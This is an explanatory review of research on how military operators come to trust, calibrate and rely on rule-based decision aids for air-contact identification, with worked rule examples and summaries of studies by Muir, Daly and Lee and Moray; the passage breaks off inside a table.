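# Operator trust in knowledge-based decision-support systems for military command and control

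## Rule-based advice in command and control, and what it means to trust it

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to assess a situation, make decisions and direct those forces. Since at least the 1970s, defence laboratories have tried to put some of the expertise behind those decisions into software. A knowledge-based system stores this expertise explicitly, often as if-then rules, and applies it to the facts of a case to reach a conclusion, such as that an approaching aircraft is probably an airliner. The conclusion is advice that an operator, who may be a crew member at a console or the captain of a ship, can accept, change or reject. Any system that informs or recommends while a person keeps the decision is a decision-support system, or decision aid.

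A decision aid can fail because its advice is wrong or because the operator ignores good advice. Naval air defence shows both dangers clearly, and researchers have studied its officers for decades.

### What an air-defence officer decides

The crew of a warship follows nearby air and sea traffic from its combat information centre, a room of consoles fed by radar and other sensors. When an aircraft appears, the team there tries to identify it and judge whether it is a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a broad choice between engaging the aircraft, monitoring it and doing nothing. The ship's orders and the political situation largely determine this choice, and within it the officers pick specific actions, such as changing course, sending a verbal warning or illuminating the aircraft with radar.

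People can die when a commander fails to engage a hostile aircraft or engages a harmless one. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark did not engage an inbound aircraft that he believed harmless, and its attack killed members of his crew. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its commander had taken for an attacker, killing everyone aboard. The two incidents led the US Navy to start a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which produced much of what researchers know about how officers in this position think.

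The time available depends on how far away the radar detects the contact. *Direct Perception Displays for Military Radar-Based Air Surveillance* (Witt, Grandt and Küttelwesch, 2009) gives the range of the long-range radar on the German Navy's class 124 frigates as about 400 km for a target as large as a bomber. An aircraft at 900 km/h covers that distance in 27 minutes. An aircraft first detected at 100 km leaves less than seven minutes, and a low-flying missile that comes over the horizon at 30 km, at 300 metres a second, leaves 100 seconds. The officer can rarely spend all of that time on one contact, because he or she must also watch other aircraft, deal with voice messages and report to superiors.

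Information is plentiful but seldom decisive. Hutchins and colleagues write that, with full data, a decision maker would use about twelve variables to infer an aircraft's identity and intent, and that two or three of them are inconclusive. Altitude is a typical example. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and look harder at one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for an innocent reason.

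*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes how experienced US Navy personnel cope with this. The study identified 18 cues, and each participant typically used 6 to 13 of them. The six most important were the contact's origin, its reply to an electronic identification query, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an air lane and radar signature. Participants seemed to start by guessing the kind of aircraft and then to check each cue against what such an aircraft would do. When a cue did not fit, they kept the guess, and in about 36% of such cases they gave an explanation that reconciled the cue with the guess.

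Officers also make memory errors. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes officers in simulated missions who confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. Much of the case for a rule-based aid is that software does not make this kind of error and can apply the same test to the fortieth contact as to the first.

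### How a rule base reaches a conclusion

A classic knowledge-based system keeps its rules apart from the program that applies them. The knowledge base contains the rules, and a separate working memory contains the facts of the present case. The inference engine is a general program that compares the facts with the rules. When all the conditions of a rule hold, the rule "fires", and the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the working memory, where it may satisfy the conditions of another rule. The process stops when no further rule can fire. *Knowledgeable Opponent Models for Enemy Submarine Tactics in Training Simulators* (1978) describes the same arrangement in the vocabulary of its time, with "productions" that pair a situation with an action and a triggering mechanism that applies them.

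Suppose a ship's decision aid receives four facts about each air contact: whether it is inside a published airway, whether it is climbing, level or descending, its transponder's reply, and its speed. A transponder is a radio that answers a radar query with an identity code. The aid's knowledge base has five rules.

1. If the contact is inside an airway and its transponder gives a civil reply, then its profile is "airline traffic".
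2. If the contact is outside every airway and is descending, then its profile is "possible attack run".
3. If the profile is "possible attack run", the transponder gives no reply and the speed is above 300 knots, then the contact is hostile.
4. If the profile is "airline traffic" and the speed is below 550 knots, then the contact is civil.
5. If rules 1 to 4 have produced neither "hostile" nor "civil", then the contact is unknown.

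Suppose a contact appears six nautical miles outside the nearest airway, descending at 380 knots, with no transponder reply. On the first pass, rule 1 fails because the contact is not in an airway. Rule 2 fires and adds "possible attack run" to the working memory. On the second pass, that entry, the missing reply and the speed together satisfy rule 3, and the aid displays "hostile". Rule 4 never applies, and rule 5 is not needed. If the transponder had given a civil reply, rule 3 would have failed and the aid would have displayed "unknown".

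The engine can also run backward. The operator proposes "hostile", and the engine finds that only rule 3 yields that conclusion, then works back through rule 2 to list the facts that would have to be true. The 1978 submarine report listed this among the advantages of production rules, along with the ability to answer how or why the system reached a conclusion.

Every step in the example is correct, but the conclusion may still be false. An airliner with a failed transponder that leaves its airway to avoid a thunderstorm, while descending toward a coastal airport, yields the same four facts, and the rules do not cover weather or flight plans. The opposite error is also easy to construct. A military aircraft that stays inside an airway at 450 knots and transmits a copied civil code gets the label "civil" however its altitude changes, because rules 1 and 4 do not refer to altitude. An officer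 who has read the five lines can say in advance which contacts the aid will get wrong, but cannot tell from them how often such contacts turn up.

Rule-based advice can also be wrong because the facts it relies on are wrong or incomplete. Witt and colleagues explain that on the class 124 frigates, one officer configures the radar and another, the anti-air warfare officer, judges the threats. The first officer can restrict the radar to certain sectors. With the displays then in service, the anti-air warfare officer learned of this by word of mouth and had to remember it. A rule base that treats the resulting picture as complete can give wrong advice even if its rules are correct.

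Real rule bases weigh evidence more finely than this one. Liebhaber and Feher turned their findings about officers into a rule-based algorithm that starts from a template for a type of aircraft, with expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating. Each reading then adjusts the rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm always examines the six critical cues, and it examines the others only if something among the six is unexpected. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at r = .708 (p = .022), so the two sets of ratings share about half their variance. That p-value is consistent with a comparison over about ten contacts, so the estimate is imprecise. The correlation also measures agreement with experts, so if the experts share a blind spot, reproducing it would raise the correlation.

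### Systems built for naval officers

Few published accounts of military knowledge-based systems report a test with the intended users. *Modeling the Acquisition and Representation of Knowledge for Distributed Tactical Decision Making* (Hamill and Stewart, 1986) is typical of the ambitious early work. It proposed linked knowledge bases that would hold doctrine and the commanders' own tactical knowledge, so that a commander who had lost radio contact could still estimate what his peers were likely to do. After a year, the project had produced a research tool for interviewing officers and running test scenarios, but it was still some way from an aid that could be used at sea.

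The German research institute FGAN, where Witt and colleagues worked, built displays for the naval anti-air warfare officer that store prior knowledge as a "normal range" for each attribute of a contact, including distance, altitude, speed, course and radar emissions. The displays draw the current values as a closed figure. A symmetrical figure means the contact is uncritical, and a spike shows which attribute is out of range. The displays leave the classification to the officer. Witt and colleagues report that they did better than existing German naval displays in several rounds of evaluation, but give no figures.

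Researchers at FGAN's successor, the Fraunhofer institute FKIE, went on to develop the Cognitive and Cooperative Assistance System (COGAS), which helps identify air targets on German ships. Özyurt, Döring and Flemisch describe it as a memory of prior knowledge, a memory of the present situation and a set of processing activities, which correspond closely to the knowledge base, working memory and inference engine of the five-rule example. The researchers first simulated the work of the combat information centre with and without the assistant. *A Cooperative Automation Concept for User-oriented Support of Air Target Identification* (Özyurt, Flemisch and Döring, 2015) summarises a later evaluation with naval operators, who made more correct decisions and identified contacts faster, with no rise in stress. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's own developers, who ran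 the evaluation partly to improve the design. Better decisions also do not show whether the operators trusted the assistant to the right degree.

The TADMUS prototype had the more detailed test, and its designers were warier of giving advice. They wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so most of the display reorganised data the ship already had. One module went further and listed the evidence for and against the system's current assessment of a contact, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept to agree with it. Eight expert Navy teams each worked through two simulated scenarios with the prototype beside their usual equipment and two without it. Morrison and colleagues found that teams using the prototype sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent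 threats. The experiment could not separate the effects of the individual modules.

The officers' reactions to particular parts of the system are still suggestive. The tested version included a panel of coloured squares that showed how well a contact matched the template of a known threat. This panel came closer than anything else on the screen to showing a rule base's conclusion directly. The officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers removed it. Experienced personnel also considered the automatic ranking of high-threat contacts too simple, according to Liebhaber and Feher, whose own algorithm came from studies prompted by that complaint.

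Most current military AI, such as the models that pick out objects in imagery for the US military's Maven Smart System, learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. What a model learns is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers can inspect the weights, but no single weight stands for "outside every airway", so they find out what the model does mainly by testing it. With a rule base, an officer can read the rules and see which ones fired in a given case (a rule trace). A large language model can write a fluent justification for its answer, but that justification need not describe the computation that produced the answer. In a rule base, raising the threshold in rule 3 from 300 to 350 knots changes the result only for descending contacts between those speeds that are outside the airways and give no transponder reply. Retraining a learned model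 can shift its answers on cases that nobody meant to change, so experience with the old version is a weaker guide to the new one. The advantage of written rules shrinks as their number grows, because a person can read each of several thousand interacting rules and still not foresee the outcome.

### Trust and reliance

This field mostly uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or automation, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, an officer needs to trust an aid only when there isn't time to verify every label and the officer has something to lose if one is wrong.

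Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice. Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the state of being at risk, but Lee and See argue for keeping attitudes, intentions and behaviour separate. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all intervene, so a researcher who equates trust with reliance will mistake the effects of a busy watch for a change in the operator's attitude.

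So an operator can trust an aid without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. On a ship, this could be an officer who trusts the five-rule aid but has only 100 seconds to deal with a missile. Calling up the aid's assessment would take 15 seconds, so she acts on the radar picture instead.

Operators also sometimes rely on an aid they trust little. Suppose the same officer has seen the aid mislabel a medical flight with a dead transponder as "hostile", and has thought poorly of it since. Later, 30 contacts appear on her screen while two of her team are busy with a radar fault. She cannot examine all 30, so she accepts the aid's "civil" labels without checking them and concentrates on the rest. An observer who counted how often she followed the advice would record high reliance and might well infer, wrongly,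 that she had high trust in the aid.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They add that people can trust a system as a whole or trust particular functions, a distinction that is important for a rule base. Suppose that over several months the five-rule aid labels 180 contacts civil and 20 hostile, and later inquiry confirms 176 of the civil labels and 12 of the hostile ones. Its reliability, the share of cases in which the output is correct, is 188 out of 200, or 94%. An officer whose trust matches that overall figure overtrusts the hostile label, which could lead her to fire and is right only 60% of the time.

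Poor calibration does harm when it leads operators to rely on advice too much or too little. Over-reliance, also called misuse or automation bias, means following advice that the operator should have rejected. Under-reliance, also called disuse or algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that the operator should have followed. What the operator should have done depends on the evidence she had, so accepting wrong advice is not always over-reliance. An officer who accepted all 180 civil labels accepted four that were wrong. If nothing on her screen distinguished those four from the others, she had no better policy, since rejecting four labels at random would almost certainly have meant rejecting correct ones. But if one of the four aircraft had turned toward the ship and ignored two radio warnings, she had evidence that none of the five rules takes into account, and accepting the label was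 over-reliance.

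## How competence and predictability earn an operator's trust

To avoid that kind of mistake, the officer needs some idea of the aid's strengths and weaknesses before an aircraft turns toward her ship. Most accounts of what she should look for include two qualities, under various names. Competence is how well the aid does its job, and predictability is how well she can anticipate what it will do, including when it will be wrong. The two are useful in different ways, though some early theory did not separate them. In the experiments, people's trust mostly follows the aid's actual or apparent competence, while predictability helps an officer decide which advice to trust.

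### Sheridan's seven attributes

In 1988 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote one of the first papers on trust in military command and control systems. He proposed seven attributes on which such trust depends. He restated them in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019), and assigned the first five below to the system and the last two to its user.

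1. Reliability: the system makes few errors.
2. Usefulness: it does what is most important to the user.
3. Robustness: it can handle variations of the task.
4. Understandability: the user can see how and why it does what it does.
5. Explication of intent: it shows the user what it will do next.
6. Familiarity: the user has past experience of it.
7. Dependence: the user depends on it, as compared with other ways of doing the job.

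The five-rule aid for air contacts does well on understandability because an officer can read all five rules in a minute. It does badly on robustness because none of the rules covers weather or a broken transponder. Explication of intent hardly applies to an aid that only labels contacts, but it would become important if the aid also assigned missiles to them. Dependence is high for an officer with 30 contacts and two busy colleagues, whatever she thinks of the aid.

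The scheme does not list predictability separately, and its place there seems to have shifted. Mark Daly, a US Air Force captain, summarised the 1988 paper in his master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002). According to Daly, reliability originally covered "reliable, predictable, and consistent functioning". By 2019 Sheridan had defined reliability as the lack of error and treated predictability as close to understandability, since a user who understands a system can foresee what it will do. The later version is better for rule-based advice, because an aid can be wrong about one contact in ten and still be predictable if the officer knows what those contacts have in common.

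A list like this does not show how much each attribute counts, which Sheridan thinks depends entirely on context. When a nuclear reactor must shut down automatically, there is no time for explanations, so reliability is nearly all that counts. A person may return a coffee maker, however reliable, because she cannot understand the instructions. The naval officer takes part in every decision and her judgement can correct the aid's errors, so she has a use for understandability that the reactor's operators do not. But Sheridan's 2019 article is a concept paper without data. This is an argument about how much each attribute should count, and experiments have to establish how much each counts in practice.

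### Muir's account: what people expect and when they come to expect it

In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, combined two theories of trust between people into a theory of trust in machines.

The first came from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 described trust as three expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist. They expect their partners to perform their roles with technical competence. They also expect partners with obligations toward them to honour those obligations, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility. For the officer at her console, the first expectation includes that an aircraft on an attack run will descend tomorrow as it did yesterday. The second is that the aid will label contacts correctly. The third is that the people who built the aid and those who maintain it have acted in good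 faith and in her interest.

Muir treated technical competence as central to trust, and Barber had already divided it into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance. In *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, a report for the US Air Force, Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998) inferred from this that a user who lacks the knowledge in a decision aid cannot judge its competence and has to assume that the people who built it acted responsibly. For example, a junior officer who receives a threat rating from a model of electronic emissions that she never studied is trusting the people who built the model. An explanation of the rating may help her, but only if she can follow it.

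Llinas and colleagues also set out Muir's idea as an equation that experimenters could fit to data:

T = B0 + B1X1 + B2X2 + B3X3 + B4X1X2 + B5X1X3 + B6X2X3 + B7X1X2X3

Here T is trust, X1 is the expected persistence of natural and moral order, X2 is technical competence and X3 is fiduciary responsibility. The equation is a framework for experiments, which would have to estimate the weights, the B's. In the first four terms, each expectation contributes separately. The products allow one expectation to change the effect of another, so one more point of perceived competence raises trust by B2 + B4X1 + B6X3 + B7X1X3. Suppose, for illustration, that B2 is 0.2, B6 is 0.1, and B4 and B7 are zero. For an officer who rates responsibility at 5, an extra point of competence adds 0.7 to her trust. For one who suspects tampering and rates responsibility at 1, it adds only 0.3. This seems a reasonable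 way to think about an aid in wartime, when an enemy may have corrupted its data.

Muir's other source was a theory of close relationships that the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published in 1985. They described three bases of trust that develop in order. At first people base their trust on the partner's predictability, which they judge from repeated behaviour. With more experience they base it on dependability, a stable quality they attribute to the partner. Finally they develop faith, the belief that the partner will behave well in circumstances that neither has met yet.

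Under this theory, an officer using the five-rule aid first notices that it gives similar contacts the same label. After some months, she comes to think of it as dependable on airliners. Eventually she trusts it to work in a war, though she has used it only in peacetime. Llinas and colleagues point out two ways this progress can go wrong. People read too much into small samples, so a short run of good labels can make her more confident than she should be. And if she overrides the aid in every risky case, she never learns how it performs in those cases, so she has no evidence that it is dependable where she needs it most.

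### What happened in the pasteurisation plant

Muir and Neville Moray tested the account in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). They trained students to operate a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where the students could leave a pump under automatic control or set it by hand. Across two experiments, Muir and Moray varied how well the automation worked, asked the students to rate the machine's qualities and their trust in it, and recorded when they used the automation.

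Perceived competence explained the trust ratings best. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall output. The operators used the automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted a component, the less effort they spent monitoring it. When they lost trust in one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their trust in an independent component in the same plant did not fall.

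The stages came in roughly the reverse of the order that the theory of close relationships predicted. Faith was the best guide to an operator's trust at the start, then dependability, and predictability only later. This makes sense for machines, because people who sit down at a new control system usually assume that competent engineers designed it and that somebody tested it, even before they have evidence. They have less reason to assume goodwill when they meet a stranger. Llinas and colleagues similarly argue from theory that a user may trust an aid more the less she knows about it. This is a risk for a navy introducing a new aid, because its officers' trust in the first weeks will rest mainly on the aid's reputation.

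Muir and Moray found that a small error that varied unpredictably could damage trust more than a larger constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little by asking for more, but this doesn't work for a pump that unpredictably delivers 5% too much or 5% too little.

It is harder to say how much of this carries over to military decision aids. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, doubt that results from process-control tasks generalise to consumer products, which rarely need continuous monitoring and rarely lead to job loss or injury. An air-defence watch involves both continuous monitoring and severe consequences, so that objection has less force here. Feedback is a more serious difference. The pasteurisation operators could see within moments whether a pump was delivering the right flow, but an officer who labels a contact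 civil and watches it fly away may never learn what it was. Llinas and colleagues mention experiments in complex domains in which researchers planted errors in a decision aid's output, and the operators accepted the results with high confidence. If trust depends on perceived competence, an officer who can seldom observe an aid's competence directly may base her trust on what other people told her about it.

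Tests with decision aids show the same link between trust and perceived performance. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor gave participants an aid of either high or low reliability and found that their perception of its reliability directly influenced their trust. Showing them the aid's algorithm, as text or as a diagram, also affected trust.

### Daly's experiment with an airborne command task

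Daly studied the question in a military setting, with 40 participants who were not experienced in the job he gave them. They were officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology, from second lieutenant to major, and cadets from a nearby university's officer training unit. Each played a weapons director, the crew member on an E-3 radar aircraft who directs fighters and other aircraft against an enemy. The mission was to defend the airspace around Malta and, if resources allowed, attack enemy bases on Gozo.

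The simulator included an aid that recommended which aircraft to send against which target. According to the training slides, its algorithms were developed with experienced weapons directors, so it was at least similar to a knowledge-based system. A participant could accept one recommendation with a click, accept all the current ones from a menu, or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse. Recommendations stayed on the screen for only a few seconds.

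Participants completed two 15-minute practice sessions, the second of which introduced the aid, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Each then read a briefing, flew the main scenario and filled in the questionnaire again. Daly varied two things, which gave him four groups of ten. Half the participants had about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy units as the other half. Half read a briefing that reported an information warfare attack, an enemy's deliberate interference with the system. According to this briefing, the displays worked normally, but the attack had made the algorithms behind the recommendations about 15% less effective and reliable.

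The attack was fictional. The computers were too slow to run the software in the mode that would have let Daly tamper with the data during play, so every group used the same aid in the same condition, and only the description differed. The results below give trust and predictability on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6. The predictability averages are calculated from the individual scores in Daly's appendix.

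| Briefing | Task load | Trust before | Trust after | Predictability after | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Low | 4.99 | 4.72 | 4.3 | 82% |
| Attack | Low | 5.29 | 3.54 | 3.7 | 42% |
| No attack | High | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.3 | 84% |
| Attack | High | 4.93 | 3.38 | 3.1 | 62% |

Before the briefing, trust was high in every group and did not differ significantly between them. That fits Muir and Moray's finding about early faith, since participants had used the aid for about a quarter of an hour. A few lines of text about the attack then lowered trust in the aid by more than a point and a half in both groups that read them.

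Daly found that, across all 40 participants, trust correlated with perceived predictability at 0.48 before the briefing and 0.68 after the scenario, and with perceived dependability at 0.57 and 0.69. Trust after the scenario also correlated at 0.68 with the share of recommendations a participant had accepted. Daly concluded that predictability and dependability are components of trust, and that trust leads people to use automation. He interpreted the rise in the first two correlations as a sign that trust strengthens with time.

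The experiment cannot show that predictability produced trust, because the experimenters did not vary how predictable the aid was. The correlation between the two could also arise if trust made the aid seem more predictable, or if people answered the whole questionnaire in the same way. It always presented seven statements about trust, then three about predictability, then one about dependability. Someone who generally liked the aid, or who tended to circle high numbers, would score high on all three.

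The ratings in the table make the second and third possibilities hard to dismiss. Participants who read about the attack rated the aid's predictability about 0.9 points lower, on average, than those who did not. Both groups rated the same software, so the difference can't have come from how it behaved. Those who read about the attack may have inferred unpredictability from the briefing or marked down a system they no longer liked.

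The briefing also explains much of the size of the later correlations. It lowered trust, predictability, dependability and acceptance together in 20 of the 40 people, which is enough to produce a strong correlation across the whole sample even if the measures are barely related within each group. Daly's appendix gives each participant's scores, so one can remove the differences between group averages. The correlation of trust with predictability then falls from 0.68 to about 0.42, with dependability from 0.69 to 0.39, and with use from 0.68 to 0.45. These correlations are still respectable for a questionnaire. But 0.42 is no higher than the 0.48 found before the briefing, so the apparent growth over time probably reflects the gap that the briefing opened between the groups.

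Another problem with the correlation between trust and use is that it partly compares what participants did with their own account of what they did. Two of the trust statements were "The agent influenced my decisions" and "I trusted the agent's recommendations", and several others were about whether the person had been willing to accept recommendations in various situations. Participants responded to these statements after the scenario, when they knew how many recommendations they had accepted.

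None of this applies to the effect of the briefing, because Daly assigned people to groups at random. Those who read about the attack accepted far fewer recommendations, which is good evidence that information about an aid's competence can change both trust and reliance even when the aid stays the same. It does not show that the participants responded sensibly. If a 15% loss of effectiveness meant that about one recommendation in seven was poor, a person who accepted only 42% of them was turning down many good ones, which made sense only if she could do better by hand. The simulator scored each player, but Daly does not compare the groups' scores. Some unaccepted recommendations may also have expired before anyone got to them.

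Daly was mainly interested in task load. The warning reduced acceptance by 41 percentage points when people had little to do and by 22 points when they were busy, and he concluded that heavy load weakens the effect of distrust on use. The comparison he relied on, 42% against 62%, is statistically significant. However, his conclusion depends on whether the 41-point drop differs from the 22-point drop, and a direct test of that difference, using the thesis's own averages and error variance, gives a p-value of about .055. The individual scores suggest the same pattern. With group averages removed, trust and use correlate at about 0.64 among the 20 people with low load and 0.08 among the 20 with high load. With so few people at each load level, this is only a promising lead for the other studies of workload. It is consistent with the case of the officer who accepts labels from an aid she thinks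 poorly of because 30 contacts have appeared at once.

### Why a similar thesis found nothing

A year earlier, at the same institute, Gregory Fields ran two command-and-control experiments and got a different result. In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001), he varied the information that a system supplied and how effective participants thought its external safeguards were. He expected an information attack to make participants behave less trustingly and safeguards to make them behave more trustingly. The attack had no effect, and safeguards made participants behave less trustingly.

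Daly offers an explanation for the first result. Participants in the earlier study reported that they were too busy with the task to contact a source who could verify suspect information, or forgot that they could. If so, the study measured their workload as much as their trust. The two theses also created doubt in different ways. Daly's briefing explicitly stated which part of the system to doubt and by roughly how much. Participants only had to remember one paragraph, and all 20 who had read it confirmed afterwards that their scenario had involved an attack.

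Trust may depend on what people think caused a fault, as well as on its size. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) reports an experiment that gave some support to the idea that the cause of a failure affects trust and use. In Daly's account of the research programme behind it, the causes compared were sabotage, an ordinary hardware or software failure, and no stated cause. In Muir's terms, a broken part is a lapse of competence, while sabotage also means that the aid may now serve someone else's interests instead of the officer's.

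### Equal accuracy, different predictability

Neither Muir and Moray nor Daly compared two aids that were equally accurate but differed in predictability. A hypothetical comparison of this kind shows why an officer should care about predictability even if her feelings of trust depend on the aid's competence.

Suppose two aids use the five air-contact rules, and each labels 188 of 200 contacts correctly, so both are 94% reliable. The first aid makes all its mistakes on the approach to a coastal airfield that airlines share with the opposing air force. Hills there block transponder replies. Any aircraft that descends outside the airway above 300 knots satisfies rules 2 and 3, so the aid labels it hostile. Twenty contacts fly this approach. The aid is right about the eight military aircraft on attack runs and wrong about the 12 airliners. It labels the other 180 contacts correctly.

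The second aid has the same rules but a faulty data link, which occasionally corrupts a speed or transponder reply before it reaches the rules. Its 12 mistakes follow no pattern, and nothing on the officer's screen identifies them.

Suppose the officer can check a contact herself, by radio and against airline schedules, and is right 90% of the time, which makes her less accurate overall than either aid. With the first aid, she checks the 20 contacts near the airfield and accepts the labels for the other 180. She gets about 18 of the 20 right, so she and the aid together make about 2 mistakes in 200. With the second aid, she has no way to choose which labels to check. If she checks 20 at random, she can expect 187.2 correct decisions instead of 188. If she checks all 200, she can expect only 180. Her best policy is to accept every label, which leaves 12 mistakes.

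The two aids are equally accurate, but the second leaves her with six times as many errors as the first. The first is better only if she knows about the airfield. An officer who did not know about it would see the errors as random and would do no better with the first than with the second.

Predictability has no value apart from this. An aid that displayed "unknown" for every contact would be completely predictable but useless. It would still fit the statement in Daly's questionnaire that the aid responded consistently to similar circumstances. So would the first decision aid, which gives the same wrong label at the airfield every time it has the same facts. An officer can use that consistency well only if she knows the label is wrong there.

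Predictable errors are a risk in war that they aren't in a dairy, because an enemy who learns the rules can foresee the errors too. A pilot who knows about rules 1 and 4 can choose his route, speed and transponder code so that the aid labels his aircraft "civil". He couldn't plan around random errors. A navy shouldn't necessarily prefer random errors, but an officer's knowledge of where her aid fails is worth protecting, and the aid's past reliability is a poor guide to how well it will label contacts whose pilots have studied it.

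### Failure outside the cases that the rules' authors foresaw

The first decision aid's errors at the airfield are typical of rule bases. People write rules from the cases that they and the experts they interview can recall, and each rule refers only to the facts they thought to include. The five-rule aid has no facts about hills, so the engine handles a missing reply the same way whether the transponder is off or a ridge is blocking the signal.

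Sometimes no rule fits an unforeseen case. The five-rule aid then displays "unknown", which is safe because it prompts the officer to look for herself. At other times the case fits a rule written for other cases. The airliner behind the hills, for example, satisfies every condition of rule 3, so the aid displays "hostile" exactly as it would for an attacking jet. Nothing in the match between facts and conditions shows that the case is unusual. A rule base that covers more combinations of facts will produce fewer "unknown" labels, and the officer may take this for an improvement even though wrong labels have replaced some of them.

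Adding a rule about the airfield would fix that case but not the next gap in the rules, such as a new type of airliner that descends faster or a civil drone that flies outside every airway. Each correction also makes the rule base longer and its output harder for an officer to predict.

The same problem limits how much she can learn from a reliability figure. The first aid was right 94% of the time in a period when one contact in ten flew the shared approach. It was right on 40% of those contacts and on all the others. If the ship moves to a station where half the contacts fly the shared approach, the aid will be right only 70% of the time, though its rules are the same and she sees no sign of the change on her screen. An officer whose trust was well calibrated at the old station would now overtrust the aid without having made any new mistake.

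Unlike the engine, an officer can see things that the rules omit, such as the hills on the chart, and can ask whether they would change the answer. Llinas and colleagues use "distrust" to mean a person's belief that an aid is operating beyond the limits of its competence. Distrust in that sense, unlike Lee and See's, can be correct, and an officer who distrusts the aid only at the airfield is using it well.

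### Trust that depends on the situation

The central argument of *Trust in Decision Aids* (1998), a paper by Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman on training people to use such aids, is that the usual problem is trust that doesn't follow the conditions under which an aid performs well or badly, rather than too much or too little trust across the board. The paper treats trust as a judgement about how likely the aid is to be right in the current situation, which a person should revise as she learns more about that situation.

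Let p be the chance that the aid is right about a contact, given everything the officer can see, and q the chance that she would be right if she checked it herself. If checking took no time, she should check whenever q is greater than p. Since it does take time, she should check when (q − p), multiplied by the harm of a mistake, exceeds the harm of spending that time away from other contacts. At the shared airfield q is 0.9 and p is 0.4, and a mistake could kill a planeload of passengers, so she should be willing to spend a good deal of time checking. Elsewhere p is higher than q, and she should accept the label. If she trusted the aid equally on every contact, even at a level that matched its 94% exactly, she would accept all 200 labels.

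The evidence that people trust in this way is mixed. Muir and Moray's operators kept their distrust of one component from spreading to an independent one, but distrust did spread between functions of the same component, where it may not have been warranted. In both of Fields's experiments, people's trust in computers in a specific situation helped predict how trustingly they behaved. None of these studies checked whether people could tell when a given function was right and when it was wrong, which is the skill Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman had in mind.

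With a missile 100 seconds away, the officer has no time to estimate two probabilities. She has to do most of the work beforehand, by learning which conditions make the aid's advice unreliable, so that at the console she only has to recognise one of them. Designers can also show some of that knowledge on the screen. In *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (2014), de Visser and colleagues, including Cohen and Parasuraman, propose visual cues to bring an aid's perceived trustworthiness into line with its actual trustworthiness.

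A harder objection is that training and displays can cover only known conditions, while a rule base's most dangerous errors tend to come from conditions nobody has identified. An officer cannot look up p for a case that has never occurred, but she can notice that a contact has a feature that the rules leave out and that might plausibly affect the answer, and treat the label with more caution. To do so she has to know what the rules leave out, which an overall record of correct labels, however good, does not show.

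## How trust rises with correct advice and falls with errors

An officer's trust in a decision aid grows as the aid gives correct advice and drops when she notices an error. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an equation that estimates how far trust drops and how quickly it returns. Later researchers applied the equation to pilots. It remains the clearest starting point, although it describes people operating a simulated pasteurization plant.

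### An equation for trust in a pump

Lee and Moray's participants, who had no experience of such work, operated a simulated pasteurisation plant similar to the one that Muir and Moray used. They rated their trust in the system as they went along, at intervals of about six minutes. On some trials the plant had a fault, which made it deliver more or less than the operator had asked for. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation as:

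T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

T is trust, on a scale from 1 to 10. P is performance, as a percentage of the best that the operator and the automation could achieve together. F is the size of the fault, which Lee and Moray coded as 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. F is 0 when there is no fault. The letter t marks the current trial, and t−1 marks the previous one.

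The coefficient of 0.570 means that 57% of the previous trial's trust carries over to the current one. Each step in fault size immediately lowers trust by 0.74 points, and each point of performance raises it by 0.062. The terms for the previous trial's fault and performance reduce how much of these effects carries over. Without them, 57% of the damage from a fault would remain one trial later, but the correction of 0.400 reduces this to 17%. For a dip in performance, 36% remains after one trial. Whatever is left then shrinks by 43% on each further trial.

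The run below uses the fitted coefficients with inputs invented for illustration. The operator's trust starts at 6, and performance is 80 on every trial except the fifth, when a 30% fault (code 3) reduces it to 70.

| Trial | What happens | Trust | Trust if there had been no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 7.3 | 7.3 |
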